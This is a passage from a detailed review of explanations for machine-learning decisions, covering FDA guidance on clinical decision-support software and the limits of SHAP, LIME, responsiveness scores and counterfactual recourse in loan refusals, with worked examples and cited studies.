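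A second objection is that clinicians have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, as those in Toronto pointed out. But a doctor who repeats an unfaithful explanation would give the patient a false account of the model. The doctor can justify the decision better by describing the findings they checked themselves and how reliable the model has been for similar people.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends models that people can read directly over explanations added afterwards. She argues that an added explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. She also disputes the assumption that readable models must be less accurate, especially for tables of meaningful data. With a readable scorecard, a doctor can recalculate the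 risk and notice if someone entered the wrong age.

Readable models solve the problem of faithfulness, but they don't guarantee better decisions. People who could see the weights of the apartment price model were worse at correcting its largest errors. Even a readable model needs validation, because a doctor can know that a scorecard gives two points for a raised lab value without knowing whether two points is right for this patient.

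Ghassemi and her co-authors have the stronger argument, which is that validation should come before explanation. A hospital has little reason to explain predictions from a model that doesn't work on its patients. But the hospital should also test the decisions clinicians make with the model, using the screen they will actually see, because they may ignore a good model or follow it at the wrong times.

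Few developers seem to have tested how their devices affect patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a review of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Other devices may have been tested on past cases, but such tests don't show what happens when clinicians use the devices.

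### What the FDA asks of decision-support software

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions, the fourth of which is that its developer intends it to let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient. Software that doesn't meet all four conditions can still reach the market, but the FDA may regulate it as a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding FDA guidance document, gives the agency's current interpretation of the law.

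A good explanation cannot exempt a chest X-ray model, because software that analyses medical images fails the first condition. The fourth condition matters mainly for tools that use information such as diagnoses, symptoms and lab results. For these, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, why they are relevant and how good they have to be
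- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the patients in the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the present patient, including missing or unexpected data

The FDA says that clinicians would benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, though it doesn't specifically recommend feature attributions. One of its examples is a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guideline behind them and describes how the patient meets the guideline's criteria. The clinician can check each step. The agency also advises developers to show the most important information first, to avoid overloading the reader.

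Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart problems from a few routine measurements may be exempt from regulation, but it would be regulated if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as "time critical". At a public meeting in March, an official said that some predictions about the next 24 hours could still meet the condition, according to the transcript of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

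Excluding urgent decisions fits Fok and Weld's argument, since an explanation is useless if it takes too long to check. But clinicians can miss mistakes even when they have enough time. The antidepressant experiment is the most relevant because its recommendations concerned written case histories, not images. In it, neither feature lists nor prescribing rules of thumb clearly protected clinicians from bad recommendations.

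The information the FDA recommends is closer than a feature list to what clinicians have asked for, and some of it can be checked. There is still little direct evidence that it helps them reject wrong recommendations, and developers don't always have to test whether it does. Under the guidance, they may need to test usability "in some cases", and the official at the March meeting said the agency had no specific recommendations on what testing could show that software meets the condition. He also said that software using a language model could qualify if it sufficiently enabled clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations. A fluent rationale could appear to do this while supporting a wrong answer.

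The FDA could ask developers for a trial comparing how often clinicians follow wrong recommendations with and without the information the finished product would show. If the rates were the same, being able to review the basis for a recommendation would not have made clinicians less reliant on the software.

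## Why the most important features often fail as advice to a refused applicant

A refused loan applicant often has only the lender's letter to go on and may spend a year acting on it, whereas a clinician who gets a poor explanation can still examine the patient. In the miniature lending problem, age and savings each got a SHAP score of -0.125 for the applicant over 60 with low savings, so a letter based on these scores would give both as reasons. The applicant would probably try to save more, even though the model refuses everyone over 60.

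### Reasons without recourse

Cheon and colleagues call such explanations "reasons without recourse" and trace them to two faults. SHAP and LIME don't account for whether a person can change a feature, so an unchangeable one such as age can top the list. Their scores also don't show how changing a feature would affect the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers this second fault for SHAP. A lender that dropped age from the letter would fix only the first fault. Savings would then be the only reason given, which would encourage the applicant even more to start saving, although the score doesn't show whether that would help.

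No other rule based on these two inputs would make fewer mistakes about the 160 past applicants, so poor training isn't to blame. Of the 70 applicants over 60, 20 repaid, but most of those with low savings and most of those with high savings failed to repay, so the most accurate rule is to refuse all 70.

A lender might hope to get better reasons by comparing a refused applicant with people it approved instead of with the average past applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) examines attributions that divide up the gap between a refused applicant's score and the scores of approved applicants. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the approval line, since the lender has to explain in the refusal letter why it didn't approve the application.

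This doesn't help the applicant over 60. The miniature model approves only people under 60 with high savings, and its output for them is 1. Switching either factor to the refused applicant's value lowers the output to 0, and switching the other then changes nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each factor -0.5, so savings still tie with age.

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the Shapley rule leaves the most useful factors out of the refusal letter. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

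| Factor | Shapley score | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A letter limited to two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the applicant needed the risk score to fall by 3.5, correcting either of these alone would not be enough, but correcting either omitted factor would. The applicant would also have no reason to check the bank's figure for credit use, which the letter omits, even if it were wrong.

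Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a weakness. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, as with the applicant over 60 with low savings, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would score zero.

### Scoring a feature by the changes that would work

Cheon and colleagues propose asking the model directly. The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of feasible changes to that feature that would turn the refusal into an approval:

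$$\mu_j(x)=\frac{1}{|R_j(x)|}\sum_{x'\in R_j(x)}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x')=\text{approve}\bigr]$$

Here x is the applicant's current data, f is the model, and R_j(x) is the reachable set, meaning all versions of the data the applicant could reach by changing only feature j. Each term in the sum is 1 if the model would approve that version and 0 if it would refuse it. A score of 0 means no feasible change to this feature alone would lead to approval, and a score of 1 means any feasible change would.

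Someone has to state which changes are feasible. Cheon and colleagues write these constraints in plain language and then convert them into equations. They include rules such as:

- Nobody can choose to change their age.
- A count of late payments must be a whole number, with an upper limit of 12.
- A person's housing must be exactly one of "own", "rent" or "other".
- Someone without a savings account has a savings balance of zero.
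- An extra year of credit history makes the applicant a year older.

The last rule matters because changing one feature can bring others with it. The new data are

$$x'=x+v+z(v)$$

where v is the change to the chosen feature and z(v) is its effect on the rest. A 59-year-old who waited a year to lengthen their credit history would turn 60, and the miniature model would then refuse them on age.

Cheon and colleagues work through the case of a refused applicant aged 24 who has three loans and no guarantor. The applicant can repay loans or find a guarantor.

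| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No | Refuse |
| Repay one loan | 2 | No | Approve |
| Repay two loans | 1 | No | Refuse |
| Repay all three loans | 0 | No | Approve |
| Find a guarantor | 3 | Yes | Approve |

Two of the three feasible changes to the number of loans lead to approval, so loans score 2/3. The only feasible change to the guarantor feature also leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant has no feasible way to change it. A letter based on these scores would list the guarantor first and the loans second, and leave out age.

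Cheon and colleagues justify this order by pointing out that refusal letters name features but not how much to change them. The feature with the highest score would give the best chance of approval if the applicant picked a feasible change at random. But applicants are likely to try small changes first, and they may know nobody who would act as guarantor. Cheon and colleagues suggest one version of the score that accounts for the difficulty of each change, and another that counts a feature only if it would still work after small shifts in the applicant's other data.

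They also describe the score as an upper bound on a feature's true responsiveness, because a real applicant may face more constraints than the lender knows about. This is right for a score of 0, since removing options can't create one that works, but other scores can rise when options are removed. For example, if the 24-year-old could afford to repay only one loan, the only reachable number of loans would be two, and the score for loans would rise from 2/3 to 1.

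If every feature scores 0, either the applicant needs to change several features together, or the prediction is fixed, meaning nothing the applicant can do would lead to approval. In the first case, the letter could warn that no single change is enough. In the second, Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold the explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator.

A refusal letter could tell the applicant over 60 that age decided the outcome and that no change within their control would have led to approval. The applicant needs the first fact to contest the refusal, and the second would spare them a pointless year of saving. Withholding the explanation would also spare them that year, but it would hide the role of age.

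### Two ways to calculate the score

If a feature and everything it affects have a limited number of possible values, software can calculate the score exactly by listing every reachable version of the applicant's data and running the model on each one. To build the list, it takes each possible value of the feature and searches for the nearest version that satisfies all the constraints. It then excludes that version and searches again until none are left.

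Income and other continuous features have too many values to list, so the software samples them. It generates a random change within the feature's limits and discards it if the result violates the constraints that link features. Once it has enough feasible versions, it runs the model on them and calculates the share that lead to approval.

The sample has to be large enough that a score of zero is credible. Cheon and colleagues used 500 versions per feature. If 1% of feasible changes would work, the chance of missing all of them is

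$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.007$$

A feature that works only in a very narrow range could still go unnoticed.

Both procedures need only the model's outputs, so they work for any type of model. The reachable sets depend on the applicants and the constraints, not on the model, so a lender can build them once and use them to compare several models before launch.

### Results on three credit datasets

Cheon and colleagues tested explanations on three public datasets. The first, from the credit-scoring company FICO, covers people who applied for loans secured on their homes (5,842 after data cleaning). The second is a German dataset from 1994 with 1,000 credit applicants, and the third, Give Me Some Credit, covers 120,268 borrowers. The researchers divided continuous features into bands so they could calculate exact scores.

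On each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest and an XGBoost model, which each combine many decision trees. They then worked out what would have to change for each refused applicant to be approved.

| Dataset | Model | Changing one feature is enough | Only changing several works | No recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
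| FICO | Random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| FICO | XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| German | Random forest | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| German | XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

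The choice of model made a large difference to applicants. On the FICO data, the three models were almost equally good at telling who would repay (0.785 to 0.790 on new cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), and they refused similar shares of people. Yet more than half of the applicants XGBoost refused had no recourse, compared with 22.2% for logistic regression. A lender that checked this before launch could have chosen logistic regression with almost no loss of accuracy. No type of model was best on all three datasets, so the lender would have to run the check on its own data.

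The researchers next listed up to four features to explain each refusal, as a lender would in a refusal letter. The table shows how often an applicant refused by the logistic regression could not have gained approval by changing any one of the listed features alone. For the filtered versions, they first removed features that nobody can change.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Filtered LIME | Filtered SHAP |
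|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 92.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| German | 91.7% | 100% | 59.4% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 65.5% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 33.1% |

These figures make the attribution methods look somewhat worse than they are, because they include people for whom no single change would work. On the FICO data, that was 59% of refused people, so even a perfect method could not have got below 59%. A fairer comparison covers only the 41% who could have succeeded by changing one feature. SHAP named at least one such feature for 22.7% of all refused people, so it succeeded for

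$$\frac{22.7}{41.0}\approx 55\%$$

of those it could have helped. Filtering raised this to about 72%. For LIME, the figures are 18% before filtering and 57% after.

Filtering corrects the first fault but not the second. On the FICO data, 29.7% of filtered SHAP explanations named at least one feature that would have worked alone, but only 0.2% consisted entirely of such features. Nearly everyone given a useful reason would therefore have had to guess which one to act on.

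Explanations based on responsiveness scores named only features that applicants could change to get approved, an average of 2.3 of them on the FICO data. This result was guaranteed, because the researchers used the same constraints to select the features and to judge them. The more useful finding is how often the standard methods failed. For example, one SHAP explanation highlighted the average age of a person's accounts and the share of available credit in use, though the person could do nothing to change the prediction. Someone could easily spend years trying to improve those two features.

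### Advice that gives no direction or amount

Even if changing a feature would get an applicant approved, naming it may be poor advice if the letter doesn't say which way to change it or how far. To study this, Cheon and colleagues used the Give Me Some Credit dataset again, this time with the original values instead of bands. They trained another XGBoost model and examined 23,459 people it refused.

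The share of available credit in use appeared in 32.3% of the SHAP explanations, but changing it alone could lead to approval in only 10.7% of those cases. Sometimes only certain ranges would work. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them if they had cut this to below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting it to 66% would have worked, but cutting it further, to 55%, would not.

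Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP explanations, and changing it could lead to approval in 20.6% of those. However, in 10.7% of cases the person would have had to earn less. (Cheon and colleagues don't make clear whether the 10.7% is a share of all the explanations that named income or only of those in which changing it could lead to approval.) An applicant earning 4,100 a month would have got the loan only if their income had fallen by at least 581, but an applicant who read "income" in a refusal letter would assume they needed to earn more.

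Fewer than 7% of SHAP or LIME explanations named even one feature that would work in the direction people expect and keep working beyond some threshold. No explanation had only features that met both conditions.

A borrower using 55% of their credit is not obviously riskier than one using 66%, so these cases also suggest faults in the model. Giving the thresholds would improve the letter, but changing the model might be better. Cheon and colleagues suggest a linear model, in which increasing a feature always pushes the output in the same direction. This would remove the gaps but not the fixed predictions. The logistic regression on the FICO data was linear and still left 22.2% of refused people without recourse.

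### How far the results depend on the researchers' assumptions

Cheon and colleagues evaluated explanations computationally and did not test them on applicants. Their results show that standard explanations often name features that would not help an applicant get approved. They do not show that people given responsive features would choose better changes or get more loans. The study also used public datasets, not the records and approval rules of a working lender.

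The estimates of recourse depend on constraints that the researchers chose and describe as indisputable and conservative, but some are open to question. In the German data, they treated the size and length of the loan as fixed, although a refused applicant could ask for a smaller loan or a different term, so some of the people they counted as having no recourse may have had some. In the Give Me Some Credit data, they let monthly income rise from below 3,000 to above 10,000. Few people could manage that, so the estimated share who could succeed by changing one feature may be too high.

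Feasibility also differs between people. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants rejected suggested changes beyond certain limits. One said that raising their income by more than 20% would mean changing jobs. Another would not aim for a credit score above 780 because that would take years of on-time payments. A lender could ask applicants for their limits and calculate the scores within them. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites evidence that people benefit more from setting such limits than from ranking the features they would prefer to change.

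### When nearly identical applicants need opposite advice

Lenders may also want explanations to be stable, so that two people with almost the same data get almost the same advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, explanations cannot both be stable and always give advice that works.

They read attribution scores as directions, with a positive score meaning "raise this feature" and a negative score meaning "lower it". Let T(x) be the set of all points that an applicant with data x can reach and that would give the result they want. An attribution φ provides recourse if, whenever T(x) isn't empty,

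$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x)$$

The scores have to point from the applicant towards at least one change that works. This requirement is weak, because any working change will do and the size of the scores doesn't matter. If no change would work, any scores meet the requirement. An attribution is stable if it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the input x never makes the scores jump.

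Suppose a lender offers one type of loan up to $10,000 and another starting at $30,000, and its model refuses every request in between. Applicants can change the amount they request by up to $12,000.

| Amount requested | Change that would lead to approval |
|---|---|
| Above $10,000 but below $18,000 | Ask for less |
| $18,000 to $22,000 | Ask for less or ask for more |
| Above $22,000 but below $30,000 | Ask for more |

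The score for the amount has to be negative below $18,000 and positive above $22,000. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere between. A score of zero recommends no change, although an applicant at that point could succeed by asking for either less or more. The score can avoid zero only by jumping from negative to positive. For example, a method that always recommended the nearest approved amount would advise an applicant for $19,999 to borrow less and an applicant for $20,001 to borrow more.

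Fokkema and colleagues use a similar model in their proof, then extend it to any number of features. Their theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, since the difference between the counterfactual and the applicant's present data is a list of changes. A counterfactual within the applicant's reach always gives advice that works, so stability must sometimes fail.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad give scores that change continuously with the input, so they must sometimes fail to provide recourse. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a lower output from a model whose output is highest at x = 0 and falls on both sides. With 0 as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives a negative score to everyone except the person at 0. A negative score means decreasing x, so people to the right of 0 would move towards the peak, and those far enough to the right can't get past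 it to the lower outputs on the other side.

A more practical example came from van Erven's own failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. The researchers built a model that accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. In one rejected picture, the two were equally bright. Making the background darker or lighter would have got the picture accepted, but the heatmaps from SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods were completely flat, so the user could not tell from them what to change.

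The theorem shows that such models exist, but not how many applicants they affect. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most models more complex than a linear one, because it arises whenever the applicants who can succeed by raising a feature partly overlap with those who can succeed by lowering it. The Give Me Some Credit example had the necessary gap between approval ranges. Someone with otherwise the same data who used 58% of their available credit would be about midway between the two ranges, and could succeed by using either less credit or more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that retraining a model can change the ranking of correlated features, which can also change the advice.

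### Ways round the conflict

Responsiveness scores avoid the jump in the loan example. For an applicant asking for $20,000, the reachable amounts run from $8,000 to $32,000, and the model would approve one-sixth of them. That share is the score, and it is almost the same at $19,999 and $20,001. But it is stable only because it doesn't tell the applicant whether to ask for less or more. Cheon and colleagues found that the lack of such direction was one of the main problems with ordinary refusal letters.

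Fokkema and colleagues think that when advice can't be both effective and stable, effectiveness should come first. A lender could accept occasional sudden jumps in its advice. For a simple approval decision without constraints, these jumps happen only at a vanishingly small set of points, but anyone close to such a point could get very different advice after a small change in their data.

Another option is to use a model that avoids the conflict. For approval decisions without constraints, the conflict can't arise if any mixture of two approved applicants is also approved, so that the approved region has no gaps or dents. Each refused applicant then has a single nearest approved point, which moves smoothly as the applicant's data change. Linear models meet this condition. The lender with two types of loan doesn't, because $20,000 lies between two amounts it approves, and few complex models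 would.

The lender could also describe the change in different terms. In the photograph example, the advice could be to increase the contrast, which is correct whether the user makes the background darker or lighter. This works if the new term means something to the user and has a simple relation to the decision. Such a term is harder to find for a credit model with dozens of features.

Finally, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several options instead of one. The lender could tell an applicant for $20,000 to ask for at most $10,000 or at least $30,000. Small differences between applicants could still add or remove an option. Someone asking for $17,999 would have only the smaller loan within reach, while someone asking for $18,001 could choose either. But the first person's advice would also work for the second.

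## Counterfactual explanations and plans of action

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant how much each figure would have to change for them to be approved, which neither a list of features nor a responsiveness score does. The applicant still has to find a way to make those changes, and the changes still have to be enough when they reapply.

Suppose a lender calculates a score by dividing income in thousands of dollars by 10 and subtracting 2 for each open loan. It approves anyone who scores at least -1. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and three open loans scores 3 - 6 = -3, which is two points short. Closing one loan would add two points, and so would earning $20,000 more.

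### Searching for the nearest approved input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to find such changes without revealing how the model works. The software leaves the model as it is and adjusts the applicant's data, looking for the solution to

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is the altered version, f(x′) is its score and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalizes missing the target, and d measures how far the altered data lie from the real data. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several random starting points because a single search can end at a poor answer. The different answers can also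 serve as alternatives for the applicant.

In the example, closing a loan and earning $20,000 more both hit the target of -1 exactly, so the first term is zero for each and the distance decides which one the applicant hears about. Raw differences are a bad guide, since one loan and 20,000 dollars are in different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far people typically are from the median:

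$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Imagine two banks that use the same scoring formula but have different past customers. At both, the MAD for open loans is 1.

| | MAD for income | Distance to one loan fewer | Distance to $20,000 more | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $10,000 | 1 | 2 | Close a loan |
| Bank B | $25,000 | 1 | 0.8 | Earn $20,000 more |

The applicant gets opposite advice only because incomes vary more among Bank B's customers. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for this person to get a raise or pay off a loan.

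Squaring the differences before adding them up changes the advice again, because it favours small changes to everything over a large change to one thing. With income measured in units of $10,000, the nearest approved point then requires earning an extra $4,000 and closing four-fifths of a loan, but a loan can't be partly closed.

Wachter and colleagues had similar trouble with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search found that the student would need a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4, and a test score of 20.6 to get an average prediction. With the MAD distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9.

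For both Black students in the same set of examples, the counterfactual included changing their race to white. This is evidence that the prediction depended on race, and someone contesting a decision could use it. But a counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't rule out an effect of race, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

### From a different input to a feasible action

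Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search for an action instead of a nearby point:

$$\min_a\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=\text{approve},\quad a\in A(x)$$

The action a is a list of changes to the applicant's data, and A(x) contains only the changes this person could make, which excludes becoming younger or closing four-fifths of a loan. The cost replaces the distance and is meant to measure how difficult an action is. Ustun and colleagues base their cost on percentiles, so moving past many people in the population has a higher cost than moving past a few.

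Their method works for linear models and uses integer programming, which finds the best combination of choices when some must be whole numbers or yes-or-no decisions. In their experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second either to find the easiest action or to prove that no feasible action would work. A search like the one Wachter and colleagues describe can't prove this, because it may have missed an action that would work.

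The method can also produce a list of alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset and would like lenders to include in refusal letters. If the applicant in the example could earn at most $10,000 more, the options would include these:

| Action | New score | Cut-off of -1 | Cut-off of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $10,000 more | -2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Close one loan | -1 | Approve | Refuse |
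| Close one loan and earn $10,000 more | 0 | Approve | Approve |
| Close two loans | 1 | Approve | Approve |

Bank B's advice to earn $20,000 more is now excluded because the applicant can't follow it. But someone still has to set limits on how much an applicant's circumstances can change. If the lender allows any income at all, the software will report that everyone has recourse, even people who would need to become millionaires to be approved.

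### When one change causes others

Adding a to x assumes that everything the applicant doesn't deliberately change stays the same. Suppose the only job that pays $20,000 more is in another town, and the applicant has to borrow to buy a car. The extra income adds two points, the car loan subtracts two, and the score stays at -3.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that advice taken directly from a counterfactual is only certain to work if the features a person changes have no effect on the others. They propose looking for the cheapest action whose result, after all its side effects, would be an approval:

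$$\min_A\;\mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_A)=\text{approve}$$

Here x_A is the applicant's data after action A and all its effects. To calculate x_A, the software needs a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each feature depends on the other features and on circumstances particular to the person.

In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would ask for a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that

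$$\text{balance}=0.3\times\text{salary}+u$$

where u stands for whatever else affects this person's balance. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out u from the present data. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so u is $2,500.
2. Change the salary, say to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance with the same u, which gives $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The ordinary counterfactual required a raise of $25,000 because it left out the extra savings.

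Karimi and colleagues compared counterfactual advice with advice from a causal method, using the records of 50 refused people in the German credit data. No people took part, and the size of each change was measured as a share of the feature's range. Counterfactual advice required changes that were on average 39% larger than those from the causal method when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% larger when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual was to wait six years, while the causal method suggested waiting one year and asking for $800 less. The causal method was bound to do better under these rules, because it looks for the smallest changes that work according to the same causal model that the researchers used to judge both methods. The size of the gap depends on whether that model is right, and the researchers had estimated its equations by fitting straight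 lines to the data.

A lender rarely knows how a raise will affect one customer's savings. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review, describes later work by Karimi and others that averages over many possible causal models or uses the average effect of an action on similar people. These methods gave more reliable recommendations on artificial data when the causal model was incomplete. Wachter and colleagues had left causal models out because accurate ones are hard to build and explain. They also meant counterfactuals to help people find mistakes in their data. If a bank has recorded three loans instead of two, correcting the error doesn't change anyone's income, so a search without a causal model is the right one for that purpose.

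### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, set out four assumptions behind this kind of advice, including the reasons in ordinary refusal letters:

- **A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.** "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, working longer hours or waiting for a raise. If the model also counts time with the present employer, changing jobs resets it and may lead to another refusal, while waiting for a raise improves both figures.
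- **The training data show how different features compare.** One lender's data might make a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither reveals what a year or a raise would cost this applicant.
- **The decision can be treated separately from the rest of someone's life.** A person who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay put to please a lender.
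- **The model is stable, moves in one direction and has two possible outcomes.** Lenders retrain their models, more of a good thing can sometimes hurt an application, and an approval may come with an interest rate the applicant can't afford.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that omitting a factor from an explanation can do harm. An applicant told to raise their income and reduce their debt could change employers while following the advice, unaware that the model counts time in the job. A useful letter therefore has to include what should stay the same.

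The lender could address this by learning more about each applicant, including their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to give them more control. Showing applicants many options, or letting them try out changes on a screen, would require less personal information. But each answer reveals a little more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret, and the lender still decides which options to show.

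### Advice that expires

The applicant in the example might spend a year paying off one loan. If the lender raises its cut-off from -1 to 0 during that year, the applicant will reapply with a score of -1 and be refused again, even though the advice was correct when the lender gave it. Ustun and colleagues warn that a stricter cut-off can also remove recourse altogether, which would happen here if the applicant could pay off only one loan and their income couldn't rise.

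Lenders have good reasons to change their models, such as a recession. According to Barocas and colleagues, the advice can be another reason, since a model trained on past behaviour becomes less accurate when many borrowers change how they behave to meet its criteria.

One solution is to give advice with a margin. Closing two loans would have brought the applicant to 1, enough under either cut-off, but it would have taken more money and been unnecessary if the cut-off had stayed the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) belongs to a growing body of research on advice that still works after the model changes.

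Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues also made a different proposal, that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. A lender that told someone to close one loan would have to approve them once they did, whatever its current model predicted. This would move the risk of a model change from the applicant to the lender, which can bear it more easily and controls when the model changes. The lender would probably want a time limit. Its letter might then offer approval if the applicant closes any one of their loans within 12 months, takes out no new credit and still earns at least $30,000. The letter could also state the interest rate.

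### Improving the score or the ability to repay

The applicant could also merge two of the three loans into one. This would leave two open loans and raise the score to -1, so the lender would approve the applicant, who would still owe as much as before. Paying off half of each loan would halve the debt but leave the score at -3.

A model that predicts repayment well for past applicants can still be a poor guide to becoming a better borrower. People with many loans may default more often because they are short of money, in which case merging the loans wouldn't address the cause. A lender that then approved the applicant would be taking on the same risk it had refused, and the applicant could end up with another debt they can't repay.

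Barocas and colleagues treat such "gaming" as another mismatch between features and actions, because people can change the feature in ways other than the one the lender expects. In their view, the only way to prevent gaming is to predict repayment from features that help cause repayment. In the example, the ratio of total debt to income would probably be a better choice than the number of loans.

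The causal method doesn't remove this problem, because its equations describe how an applicant's features affect each other, not how they affect repayment. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as one way to increase a bank balance. In their salary example, borrowing $5,000 this way would get the applicant the loan but also increase their debt.

The same distinction applies in medicine. For a model of diabetes risk, one of Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals gave the insulin reading at which a patient's score would be 0.51. The patient can't tell from this how to reach that reading, or whether doing so would make diabetes less likely.

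### Do counterfactuals help people understand a model?

Researchers have produced counterfactual explanation methods much faster than they have tested them. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods and reported that only 21% had been tested on users (elsewhere the paper gives the number as 25). Only seven had been compared with another method in a user study. Many of the studies also had few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

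There seems to have been no full recount since the 2021 review. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* both rely on its figures, although the number of methods has since passed 350. In the 2021 review, 7% was the share that compared methods, but some papers now give it as the share with any user evaluation.

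Most of the early studies found that counterfactuals helped people more than no explanation. Some found that counterfactuals took more mental effort and worked no better than other explanations. In two later experiments by Warren and colleagues with more than 330 participants, summarised in *Designing User-Centric Metrics*, people predicted a system's output more accurately with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. However, the apartment price experiments showed that how well people predict a model's output is a poor measure of how well they make decisions.

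In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. All participants saw the AI's price. One group got no explanation, and the others got feature importance scores, a counterfactual with a single value for each feature, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations, though the single-value group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, although the paper describes the result for ranges as clear superiority.

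When participants later estimated prices and guessed the AI's predictions without help, the groups did equally well, so they had learned little from the explanations that they could reuse. People who had seen ranges were more willing to let the AI decide, except when some of the house's details were hidden. People generally made larger errors on their own than the AI did, so an explanation would have improved their estimates even if it only persuaded them to follow the AI.

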